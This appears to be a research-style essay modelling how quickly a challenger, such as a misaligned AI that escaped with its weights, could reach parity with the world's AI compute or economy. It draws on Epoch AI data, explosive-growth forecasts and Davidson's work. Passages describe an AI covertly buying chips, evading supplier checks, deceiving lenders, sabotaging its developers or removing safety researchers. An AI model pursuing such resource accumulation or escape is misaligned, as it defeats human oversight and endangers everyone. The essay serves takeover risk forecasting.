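A finishing line below parity makes sense if the majority is divided. It consists of many companies and governments that may distrust one another, and a challenger might need only to match the strongest of them while the rest stay out of the fight or accept the challenger's money. A challenger with 200,000 H100-equivalents is 4.6 relative doublings behind Google, the largest owner. The AI research group EleutherAI uses a high-risk line of 10% in a model described later.

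There are also reasons to set the finishing line above half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is less than 1% of world output. A majority that had lost its lead in chips would still have nearly all the power stations, factories and soldiers, and could cut off the electricity to any data centre it could find. A challenger might therefore need far more than 50% of the chips, or a large share of another resource as well.

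If influence over the future is proportional to resources, as in Christiano's symmetry argument, there is no finishing line. A challenger with 5% of the resources gets 5% of the influence, so the estimator should report the challenger's share at each date instead of a date of victory.

Some goals require a fixed amount of a resource rather than a share of it. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, so 200,000 could run several, however many chips everyone else has. How quickly a challenger reaches a fixed amount depends on its own growth rate, not its growth edge. A challenger that quadruples its chips each year goes from 20,000 to 200,000 in one year and eight months. If the majority triples its chips each year, the same challenger takes eight years to raise its *share* from 0.1% to 1%. Explosive growth of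 the whole economy would let the challenger reach fixed amounts sooner, even if it left shares unchanged.

### The objection that resources are the wrong thing to count

Donald Hobson's objection to Xu and Shulman covers more than theft. He called blatantly untrue their assumption that an agent "has" a definite quantity of resources and can survive sabotage by anyone who has much less. He wrote that taking over the world might depend on being first to develop self-replicating nanotechnology, which might need only insight and common laboratory equipment. A majority with nuclear weapons isn't safer for having them if an AI can send its commanders one well-crafted message that gets them to choose the target the AI wants and believe the idea was their own.

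Daniel Kokotajlo agreed and offered history as evidence. He had written AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* partly to argue against measuring a contest in resources. In the early sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire and Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire, each with fewer European soldiers than Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand. Afonso served Portugal, a small and distant kingdom, and set out to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo reports in the post that Afonso was usually outnumbered and had completed the plan by 1513.

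Kokotajlo wanted to refute the view that anyone who takes over the world must first have more power than everyone else combined, and so must either start big or outgrow the rest for a while. A parity calculation rests on that view. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called the view a simplistic model of military takeover and said the history books he had read since had not changed his overall opinion.

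The cases are suggestive but weaker than they first seem. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian, had not studied the cases in detail and remained unsure how the conquistadors had succeeded. He also chose three men who won. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region in one generation are too many to be explained by luck, but judging that would require knowing how many similar expeditions failed. Disease weakened the Aztecs and Incas, though it does not explain Afonso's victories.

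The small numbers also depend partly on how one counts. Native allies made up about 98% of Cortés's army, so he commanded about fifty times as many fighters as he had brought, an increase of 5.6 doublings. He achieved this by recruiting the Aztecs' enemies rather than by slow reinvestment. If a side's holdings include everything whose use it directs, Cortés was far less outnumbered than the size of his expedition suggests. A starting share can therefore change very fast when the majority is divided and parts of it can change sides.

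Kokotajlo also listed advantages that Alice might have over Alpha. Alpha still has a copy of Alice, and that copy might refuse to work or quietly sabotage Alpha's plans. Making the copy fully cooperative might be impossible, in which case he thought Alice would probably win however many resources Alpha had. Even if it were possible, the precautions might slow Alpha down too much. Alice could ignore laws and ethical limits that bind Alpha, though Alpha could more easily ask a government to bomb Alice's hardware. The two sides could also win in different ways. Alice might remove the leading safety researchers, break an important code, or cause a global catastrophe that destroyed most of Alpha's lead.

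Several of these can be included in a count of resources. If the majority holds 99 units but untrustworthy AI systems control 90% of them, the majority can use only 9.9. For a challenger with 1 unit, the gap ratio falls from 99 to 9.9, and the distance to parity falls from 6.6 relative doublings to 3.3. A catastrophe that destroyed 90% of the majority's holdings and spared the challenger's would have the same effect.

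A commenter called ryan_b partly defended counting. He agreed that words like "resources" and "money" reduce a contest with many dimensions to one, and that people reason too much about fixed positions in a game they don't understand. But he thought it more useful to work out why the measure fails than to drop it, and he thought using the value of the weights was a clever way to improve it.

The best reply to Hobson and Kokotajlo is that counting resources shows how large the other advantages must be. Suppose skill makes each unit of the challenger's resources as effective as k units of the majority's, which divides the gap ratio by k. To match the majority immediately, a challenger with 1% needs a k of 99, and one with 0.1% needs a k of 999. If k is 30, the first challenger still needs 1.7 relative doublings and the second needs 5.1. People who disagree about how powerful a clever AI would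 be can then argue about k, and look for evidence of how much one side has achieved per soldier, dollar or chip.

This works for tasks where more resources bring more results, such as running experiments, building robots or doing paid work, but not for a single decisive trick. If Hobson is right about nanotechnology, a challenger with the necessary insight could win from a 0.1% share as easily as from 10%, and no value of k describes that. Anyone who takes such shortcuts seriously should estimate their probability separately and use the time to parity for cases where the challenger doesn't find one.

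## Setting the majority's growth rate, and what explosive growth does to it

An error in the majority's growth rate also makes the growth edge wrong, and therefore the time to parity. The majority's rate is easier to find than the challenger's because most of the majority operates openly. Epoch AI tracks the world's AI computing power every quarter, and economists have long records of world output. But forecasters disagree about whether AI will make output grow ten times faster than it has in living memory.

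### The stock of chips and the flow of new ones

Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. That figure measures a stock, everything sold so far, whereas the nine-month doubling time measures a flow, the chips sold in each quarter. Parity means equal holdings, so the majority's growth rate should be that of a stock.

The stock's growth rate follows the growth rate of annual sales with a delay. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents during 2025, buyers added about 13.3 million that year. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, buyers add 33 million in 2026, which takes the stock to 53 million, a 2.7-fold rise. The stock grows 2.6-fold in 2027, and by 2028 it is growing at nearly the same pace as sales. If sales instead stayed at their 2025 level, the stock would still grow by two thirds in 2026 and by 40% in 2027.

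Comparing the challenger's stock growth with the majority's sales growth gives the wrong edge. If the challenger's stock quadruples each year and the majority's sales grow 2.5-fold, the calculated edge is 0.47. But if the majority's stock is tripling each year, the true edge is 0.29, and parity from a 1% share takes 16 years instead of ten.

Epoch AI's published estimates cover several periods:

| What grows | Period | Multiplies each year by | Doubling time |
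|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Since 2022 | 3.3 | 7.0 months |
| Total computing power | 2025 | 3 | 7.6 months |
| Total computing power | Latest year, reported November 2026 | 2.6 | 8.7 months |
| Quarterly sales | 2023 | 6 | 4.6 months |
| Quarterly sales | Since 2024 | 2.5 | 9.1 months |

Growth has slowed since 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs that it has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. For the next year or so, a multiplier of 2.5 to 3 for the majority is reasonable. Going from one end of that narrow range to the other moves the quadrupling challenger's parity date by six years.

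These totals include chips that their owners have since scrapped, because Epoch AI does not subtract retirements. That hardly matters while the stock grows so fast. If chips last four years and cumulative sales triple annually, only about 1% of chips ever sold are past that age. If cumulative sales grew by 30% a year instead, 35% would be, and the total would overstate the working stock by about half. A model of a slowdown therefore needs to subtract old chips.

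### How the leading developers raised their share

Yearly figures give a more exact growth edge for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates its computing power at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. During 2025, OpenAI's share of all the AI chips ever sold rose from about 6% to 9%, though its share of the chips still running was higher. OpenAI grew 4.5-fold that year while everyone else grew 2.9-fold, so its edge was 0.44. A holder that started with 1% and kept that edge would reach parity in a little over ten years.

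The size of this edge depends heavily on how much computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2024, which is uncertain. Epoch AI derives the figures above from the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a second method, which starts from what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing. The two methods nearly agree about the end of 2025, but the spending method gives 506,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024 instead of 386,000. On those figures, OpenAI grew only 3.2-fold in 2025 and its edge was 0.08. A 1% holder with that edge would need 55 years. Epoch AI prefers the first method because it takes fewer assumptions, and it is probably right to. Still, two sensible methods give edges that differ fivefold, even for the best-documented company in the field.

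Anthropic seems to have grown faster, from 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later, a factor of 5.7. The earlier figure comes from reported cloud spending. The later one rests mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's electrical capacity. Combining opposite ends of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the two figures gives growth of between about threefold and twelvefold. Anthropic therefore very probably gained share, but nobody outside the company can say how quickly.

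More recent figures are for spending rather than chips. In November 2026, Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so computing power normally grows faster than spending. But in 2026 a shortage raised the hourly price of renting a chip by about 30%, which may have cancelled the improvement for companies that rent.

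The top developers can't gain share forever, because once they use most of the supply, their growth has to match the growth of production. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their computing power each year would then require world spending on AI hardware to more than double annually.

### Better software and double counting

The amount of useful work a side can do also depends on its software. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, and much of it comes from models that need less computation. As the majority's software improves, each of its chips does more useful work, while a challenger stuck with the weights it started with doesn't get this improvement.

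If the challenger quadruples its chips each year while the majority triples its own, the ratio of the challenger's chips to the majority's grows by a third annually. The challenger's edge in useful work disappears if the majority's software also gets a third more work out of each chip every year. If that software instead gets three times as much work out of each chip every year, the edge becomes −0.81, and the ratio of the challenger's work to the majority's falls by more than half annually.

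A challenger that can keep updating its software is much better off, even if its updates always come late. Suppose it downloads open-weight models that stay four months behind the best closed ones. If software efficiency triples each year, a four-month lag means getting 1.44 times less work from each chip. This sets the challenger back once, by about half a relative doubling, and doesn't change its growth edge. But a misaligned AI might not want to hand its chips to a downloaded model, because that model could have goals of its own, leaving the AI with an alignment problem much like the one its developers had.

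Adding software to the calculation risks counting hardware improvements twice. H100-equivalents already include improvements in chips, so multiplying their growth by the yearly improvement in chips would double count it. For example, OpenAI tripled its electrical capacity in 2025, but its computing power rose by more than that because newer chips do more per watt. Using the falling cost of AI performance could also lead to double counting, since cheaper hardware accounts for some of the fall. If both sides have access to the same software, its effect cancels out, so it is simplest to leave software out.

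### What comes after the current boom

Computing power can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever, because somebody has to pay for it. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the five largest would be spending more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of that year. If AI spending of $1 trillion in 2026 kept growing by 70% a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030 and $40 trillion in 2033, more than a third of today's world output. Spending can't keep growing that fast for a decade unless the whole economy starts to grow much faster.

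If spending on AI chips settles at a fixed share of output and chips keep improving by 30% a year, sales of computing power would grow 34% a year in an economy growing at 3%, and 69% a year in one growing at 30%. Both rates are slower than today's. The world's computing power is already growing faster than nearly any forecast of explosive growth implies for output, so explosive growth would matter for chips mainly by letting their rapid growth continue. For a share of the world's wealth, explosive growth would make a huge difference from the start.

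### Forecasts of explosive growth and the economists who doubt them

The threshold of 30% a year comes from Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson compared two trends. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Over ten thousand years, however, the growth rate of world output has risen. It first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900. A curve that fits the whole series reaches infinity by 2047. Davidson did not take that literally, and he noted doubts about the ancient data. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

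The case for it rests on AI that can replace human labour. People can't multiply the human workforce by investing in it, but they can build more AI workers. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu show how far this alone could go. In a simple model in Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, technology stands still and the economy invests part of its output in machines and AI workers. Output grows by more than 30% a year if

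cost of one AI worker ≤ (savings rate)^(10/7) × $150,000

The cost covers the chips and electricity for an AI that does as much as one average American worker. They put it at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. The economy then has to save about 20% of its output, which Western countries have done before. The estimate of the brain's computation is very uncertain, and the model assumes that an AI can do all of a worker's job. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and shortages of other inputs, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

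Others expect it much sooner. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several published forecasts into growth paths for the world economy. One path follows Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, perhaps with the economy doubling several times in a year. On a slower path, growth rises steadily from about 2% in 2026 to 18% in 2045. On a third, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI raises growth only from 2.07% to 2.19%.

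Most economists are closer to Acemoglu. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public about the United States between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. If AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% by 2050, and experts as a whole expected about 4%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the 69 economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 in this scenario was 1% to 7%, so even the top was far below explosive growth. They pointed to the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, the time it takes to build power plants and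 data centres, and the fact that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth.

An earlier survey of growth experts also found them confident of slow growth, with a mean forecast of 2.1% a year per person. Davidson objected that nobody had prompted those experts to think about advanced AI. Karger and colleagues did prompt theirs, and the forecasts barely changed. Their experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Rapid progress in AI since their survey closed is therefore a reason to put more weight on the 3.5% and 4% forecasts, but it doesn't show that those forecasts are too low.

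*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) criticizes Davidson as well as Erdil and Besiroglu, though its author expects AI to transform the economy. It cites a finding that US research productivity halves every 13 years, and argues that growth depends on whatever remains scarce, including customers. The author expects a large but temporary acceleration and finds sustained 30% growth hard to imagine. Newer theoretical work hasn't settled the matter. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), a recent paper by Jones contrasts explosive growth with futures where bottlenecks hold growth back, and one by Davidson finds that automating AI research produces explosive growth only under demanding conditions.

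In 2021 Davidson listed, among the arguments against explosive growth, that no sector of the economy showed any sign of it. That argument is weaker now that spending on AI hardware is growing by well over 30% a year, though fast growth in such a small sector is little evidence about the rest of the economy.

Annual output growth rates of 3%, 18% and 30% cover most of the disagreement, so an estimator can work out the time to parity for each rather than choose one.

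### Three ways a challenger's growth can respond

Suppose the majority has been tripling each year and the challenger quadrupling, and the majority then speeds up to tenfold growth a year. Whether this helps the challenger depends on what happens to its own growth rate.

| What stays constant | Challenger now multiplies each year by | Years to parity from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Its edge over the majority (0.29) | 13.3 | 16 |
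| Its rate as a multiple of the majority's (1.26) | 18.3 | 7.6 |
| Its own growth rate (1.39) | 4 | Never |

All three challengers looked identical before the majority's growth sped up, so an investigator with data only from a period of steady growth can't tell which one they face.

If the edge is fixed, the majority's growth rate cancels out of the formula and parity still takes 16 years. The edge would be fixed if it came from the majority giving up the same fraction of its holdings every year, however fast the economy grows. In Lo and Zhao's example, aligned systems give up 5% of their resources in each cycle to serve humans. If both sides earn equal returns before that deduction, the edge stays at about 0.05 per cycle whether the returns are 3% or 300%.

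With a fixed multiple, the challenger always grows, say, 1.5 times as fast as the majority. This would happen if both sides earned the same return on what they invested and the challenger invested a larger fraction of its income. Anything that raised the return would speed up both sides in proportion and widen the edge. It is easiest to count in majority doublings:

majority doublings to parity = relative doublings needed / (multiple − 1)

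At a multiple of 1.5, a challenger with 1% needs about 13 majority doublings (6.6 / 0.5), and one with 0.1% needs about 20. At a multiple of 1.1, the figures are 66 and 100. These numbers don't depend on how fast the majority doubles, so faster growth at the same multiple shortens the wait. The next table uses a multiple of 1.5.

| Majority's growth | Majority's doubling time | Years to parity from 1% | Years to parity from 0.1% |
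|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year (median US forecast) | 28 years | 372 | 559 |
| 3.5% (economists, rapid AI progress) | 20 years | 267 | 402 |
| 7% (top of the economists' range) | 10 years | 136 | 204 |
| 18% | 4.2 years | 56 | 83 |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 2.6 years | 35 | 53 |
| Recent growth in chip sales | 9 months | 9.9 | 15 |
| Two doublings a year | 6 months | 6.6 | 10 |

If growth climbed gradually to 18% by 2045, as on the slower AI path above, the majority's resources would double almost three times by then. A 1% holder would reach parity around 2090.

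If the challenger grows 1.5 times as fast as the majority, the majority would double about thirteen times, expanding roughly 9,800-fold, before a 1% holder caught up. It would expand about a million-fold before a 0.1% holder did. If explosive growth is a temporary burst, the total growth during the burst matters more than the peak rate. At a multiple of 1.5, the ratio of the challenger's holdings to the majority's rises by the square root of the majority's growth. A burst that multiplied the majority's holdings a hundredfold would therefore raise that ratio tenfold, taking the challenger from 1% to about 9%, or from 0.1% to about 1%. A sceptic who accepts a large but temporary acceleration can therefore doubt that the challenger ever catches up, even if it does grow 1.5 times as fast.

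Explosive growth works against a challenger whose own growth rate is capped. The cap might come from how fast it can find sellers, or how much it can buy without drawing attention. Suppose the challenger starts with 1% of resources and doubles every four months, its maximum rate, while the majority doubles every nine months. The challenger gains 1.67 relative doublings a year and reaches parity in about four years. But if the majority speeds up after two years and doubles every three months, the challenger then loses one relative doubling a year.

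| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share if the majority keeps doubling every 9 months | 1% | 3% | 9% | 24% | 51% | 77% | 91% |
| Share if the majority speeds up after year 2 | 1% | 3% | 9% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The challenger's holdings grow eightfold every year in both rows. In the second row, its share peaks near 9% and falls back to 1% about three years and four months later. If the majority had sped up a year later, the share would have peaked at 24%, so the peak depends on when the majority speeds up as well as by how much.

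In the extreme case, a holder doesn't grow at all, and its size relative to the majority halves each time the majority doubles. If a challenger with 1% hid for a year without growing while the majority tripled, its share would fall to 0.34%. If the majority instead doubled every three months, the challenger's share would fall to 0.06%, and it would need four more doublings relative to the majority to catch up than it did before hiding.

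### What a two-year deadline requires

To reach parity in two years, a challenger with a 1% share needs a growth edge of 2.30 a year, however fast the majority grows. The table gives the challenger's resulting doubling time.

| Majority's doubling time | Doubling time needed from 1% | Doubling time needed from 0.1% | Challenger's rate as a multiple of the majority's (from 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 3.6 months | 2.4 months | 84 |
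| 1 year | 2.8 months | 2.0 months | 4.3 |
| 9 months | 2.6 months | 1.9 months | 3.5 |
| 3 months | 1.6 months | 1.3 months | 1.8 |
| 1 month | About 24 days | About 22 days | 1.3 |

Further down the table, the challenger has to double faster, but its growth rate can be a smaller multiple of the majority's. To reach parity in two years, it must grow 84 times as fast as the majority in an economy that doubles every 25 years, but only 28% faster in one that doubles every month, which means doubling about every 24 days. Someone who thinks of the challenger's advantage as a percentage will conclude that explosive growth makes a fast takeover easy, while someone who thinks no hidden organisation could double its hardware in 24 days will conclude the opposite. They disagree about whether there is a cap on the challenger's growth rate and how high it is.

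### A challenger that buys its chips

A challenger that buys chips shares in some of the majority's growth automatically. It benefits when manufacturers improve their chips, and its customers have more to spend when the economy booms. These effects resemble a fixed multiple, but the challenger would also depend on income, suppliers and secrecy, any of which could cap its growth.

Income is the tightest constraint on how fast an owner of chips can grow. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent in late 2024, or $17,000 a year. The large data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings. An owner who rented out such hardware for $17,000 a year and reinvested every dollar could grow by about 40% a year at most, before paying for electricity. To keep up with a stock that triples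 annually, the owner would need to earn about $55,000 a year per H100-equivalent, more than three times the rent. An AI that sells skilled work instead of bare computing time might earn that much.

The majority doesn't face this limit in the same way, because it can raise money from investors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest AI developers are planning data centres that cost far more than they currently make in profit. A challenger could borrow or raise capital only by deceiving lenders or finding some willing to deal with it.

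Renting chips avoids the upfront cost. A tenant whose copies earn more than their hourly rent can expand as fast as it finds customers and chips. But it then depends on the chips' owners, and there are few large ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A few companies could cap a tenant's growth by checking who their customers are, if they could recognise the challenger.

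Chip supply becomes a limit as the challenger grows. In the illustration where it quadruples and the majority triples, it buys only 1.5% of the world's new chips in the first year but would have to buy 60% in the year after parity. In the illustration where it doubles every four months, it would have to buy 82% in the year after parity. A buyer would become conspicuous long before it was buying all the new chips. The leading developers will face the same supply limit, but they have suppliers who want to help them.

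For a chip-buying challenger, the most realistic of these models is therefore one in which it grows at a fixed multiple of the majority's growth rate, up to a cap. While the challenger is small, faster growth in the economy probably helps it. Later, or if the majority accelerates sharply, the cap limits its growth. Explosive growth could also raise the cap, because more sellers and more automated transactions would make one strange customer harder to notice. Anyone making an estimate should state the fastest growth rate they think the challenger could sustain and compare it with the majority's. A challenger that can double every six months at best has only a modest edge over a majority whose chips now double every eight or nine months. If the majority's doubling time fell below six months, the challenger's share would start to shrink.

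## When bigger holders grow faster

The formula for the time to parity assumes that a side's growth rate doesn't depend on how much it holds. Some forecasters expect that to change once AI can do most work, because a larger stock of machines would improve technology faster, and better technology would make every machine more productive. The larger side would then grow faster just because it is larger. A smaller side that used its resources equally well would fall further behind, and even one that used them better might never catch up.

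### How much more efficient the challenger must be

A simple equation for this kind of growth is

growth rate = k × size^p

where k is a side's *efficiency*, the rate at which it would grow if it held a single unit, and p is the strength of *increasing returns*, meaning how much growth speeds up with size. If p is 0, size makes no difference. If p is 0.1, a side that doubles in size then grows 7% faster than before. If p is 1, it grows twice as fast.

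When p is above 0, growth is superexponential, because each doubling shortens the next. Suppose p is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. The second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and infinitely many doublings fit into one year. In general the equation gives an infinite size after

time to runaway = 1 / (p × current growth rate)

A majority that is now tripling each year would run away to infinity in 9.1 years if p were 0.1, and in 11 months if p were 1. Real holdings can't become infinite, so growth must stop following the equation before then. As long as the equation holds, though, the runaway date shows who wins.

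The challenger has to reach parity before the majority runs away. To see when it can, follow the quantity 1/size^p for each side. It falls in a straight line, by p × k per year, and reaches zero at the runaway date. The challenger's line starts higher because the challenger is smaller. It crosses the majority's line in time only if it hits zero first, so the challenger's runaway date has to be the earlier one. Comparing the two dates gives the condition

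challenger's efficiency / majority's efficiency > (gap ratio)^p

| p | Efficiency advantage needed from 1% | Efficiency advantage needed from 0.1% | Growth rate of an equally efficient 1% challenger, as a fraction of the majority's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Any | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 63% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 32 times | 10% |
| 1 | 99 times | 999 times | 1% |

The starting share matters far more here than in a race at constant rates, where a tenfold smaller start added only about 3.3 relative doublings. If p is 1, a challenger with a tenfold smaller start must be ten times more efficient to win at all.

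Because k × size^p is the current growth rate, the condition means that the challenger wins only if it is already growing faster than the majority. A challenger that starts out growing more slowly can't overtake the majority later unless its efficiency improves, because the widening size gap keeps lowering its growth rate relative to the majority's. For example, take p = 0.1, equal efficiency and a majority that starts out tripling each year. A 1% challenger starts out doubling each year, and after four years its share has fallen to 0.08%.

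Increasing returns help a challenger that does grow faster, because everything it gains on the majority adds to its edge. If m is the majority's current growth rate and a is the challenger's efficiency divided by the majority's, parity takes

T = ((gap ratio)^p − 1) / (p × m × (a − 1))

As p approaches 0, this becomes the constant-rate formula. The next table returns to the challenger that starts with 1% and quadruples while the majority triples, but these growth rates now apply only at the start.

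| p | Efficiency advantage this implies | Years to parity | Majority's growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 times | 16 | 43-million-fold |
| 0.1 | 2.0 times | 5.3 | 6,500-fold |
| 0.5 | 12.6 times | 1.4 | 20-fold |
| 1 | 125 times | 0.7 | 4.8-fold |

The same growth edge today could therefore lead to parity in 16 years or in under nine months. The short times are possible only if the challenger is extraordinarily good at turning resources into growth, which is a reason to doubt them. If p is close to 1, a 1% holder is almost certainly growing more slowly than the majority.

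### When size doesn't help, or hurts

If p is 0, growth rates are constant, and a holder with any efficiency advantage eventually wins. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* explains that when exponential growers share one limited resource, the type with the highest capacity for growth eventually drives out all the others.

If p is negative, growth slows as a holding gets larger. Neither side runs away, so the condition above no longer applies. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) analyses the same growth law for self-copying molecules of the kind that may have preceded life. Researchers in that field call the outcome "survival of the common" when p is positive, survival of the fittest when it is zero, and "survival of everybody" when it is negative. Almost all the artificial replicators that chemists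 have tested have a negative p, typically −0.5, mainly because finished copies hinder further copying. For the historical growth of the human population, p is 1.

With a negative p, each side's share settles at a level that depends on its efficiency k, not its starting share. Karev and Koonin show that the final shares are proportional to k^(1/|p|). If p is −0.5, a challenger with twice the majority's efficiency ends up with 80%, and one with half the majority's efficiency ends up with 20%. A challenger with equal efficiency that starts at 1% approaches 50% but never reaches it. Its share is 25% when the majority has grown 4.5-fold and 40% when the majority has grown 24-fold.

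Returns to size could turn negative for AI if large holders ran short of customers, chips or electricity. Such a shortage would help the challenger only if it affected the majority more, but chip suppliers would probably serve the majority first.

### Why AI might bring increasing returns

Epoch AI has an argument for a p of around 1 that starts from how developers use their chips. A developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. More chips therefore help twice, because they run more copies and also train a better model, which gets more work out of each chip. If I is the computing power that runs the copies and T is the computing power that went into training, output is proportional to

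I × T^c

where c measures how well extra training substitutes for extra running. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling both I and T gives four times the output.

Now suppose AI systems make the chips. Each doubling of the stock of chips eventually doubles T too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c, so p equals c. Epoch AI illustrates this with a toy economy in which chips are the only capital, never wear out and make only more chips. A real economy also needs mines, power stations and factories, which would probably keep p well below c for a long time.

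The increasing returns should also run out. The trade between training and running a model usually works over a few orders of magnitude, and beyond some amount of training the model stops getting meaningfully better at a given task. If the majority reached that point first, its growth would stop speeding up while the challenger's kept accelerating. Once both had passed it, two equally efficient sides would grow at the same rate again, but the challenger would keep the smaller share it had fallen to.

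The T in the formula depends on the model, not on who runs it. A challenger that escapes with its own weights, or downloads a good open model, benefits from training the majority paid for. Each of its chips can then do as much work as one of the majority's, even though it could never have afforded the training itself. The disadvantage of being small therefore depends on how much a small holder can take from others.

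### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The same issue arises in a debate about countries. Tom Davidson, whose earlier report defined explosive growth, asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate economically without attacking anyone. He calls the post speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

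Davidson's basic argument uses a hyperbolic equation in which p is 1:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, and k is the same for every country. Under this equation, the larger of two economies grows faster, so the ratio of its output to the smaller one's keeps rising. If both grew at the same constant rate, that ratio would not change.

He also measures the lead in years. A country with 50% more output than another is about 14 years ahead if both grow 3% a year. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the other country and more than 99% of their combined output.

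The first objection is that countries that trade share many of the inputs to growth, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with the rest of the world, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. With equal efficiency, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest this way. By the condition above, a country with 25% could also do so if it were three times as efficient as everyone else. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly pass 50%. An eightfold rise relative to everyone else, similar to Britain's during its industrialisation, would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

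He doubts that a smaller country could bargain for a share above half. Its only threat is to stop trading, which would shrink its own share towards zero. So the rest of the world has no reason to offer it a better deal than one that keeps everyone's share constant.

A second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised steps carried out in many countries, and a country that cut itself off would have to reinvent the steps it lost. Davidson accepts that this would be expensive but doesn't find it decisive. If a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also withdraw gradually. And if output was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

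Davidson takes the third objection, technological diffusion, much more seriously. Followers can copy technology that the leader has to discover. He notes that OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Followers can also buy access to an AI model and train their own on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

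The leader's own companies would also spread its technology, because they could earn the most by doing so. AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, most of which are abroad. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build advanced robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. A government could forbid its companies from selling AI labour abroad, but this would make the country poorer in the short run and might lose customers to foreign competitors. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort, and thinks the most likely candidate is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips.

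A lead gained this way might not last, because the leader's growth would stop once it reached the limits of technology, and the followers could then catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

### A holder with a quarter of one percent

Davidson also considers a single company, which is much closer to the challenger's situation. The company has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months, until its rivals catch up. It acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so its share is about 0.25%. To pass $400 trillion in nine months, its machines would have to double their own number every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

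He originally thought this wouldn't happen, because he expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any job a person can. At that pace the company would need 8.6 years, even if the rest of the world didn't grow. He later added that the relevant AI would be much more capable, because AI systems would first have rapidly improved their own software for some time. He then thought the takeover more plausible but still unlikely, and it would require governments not to interfere.

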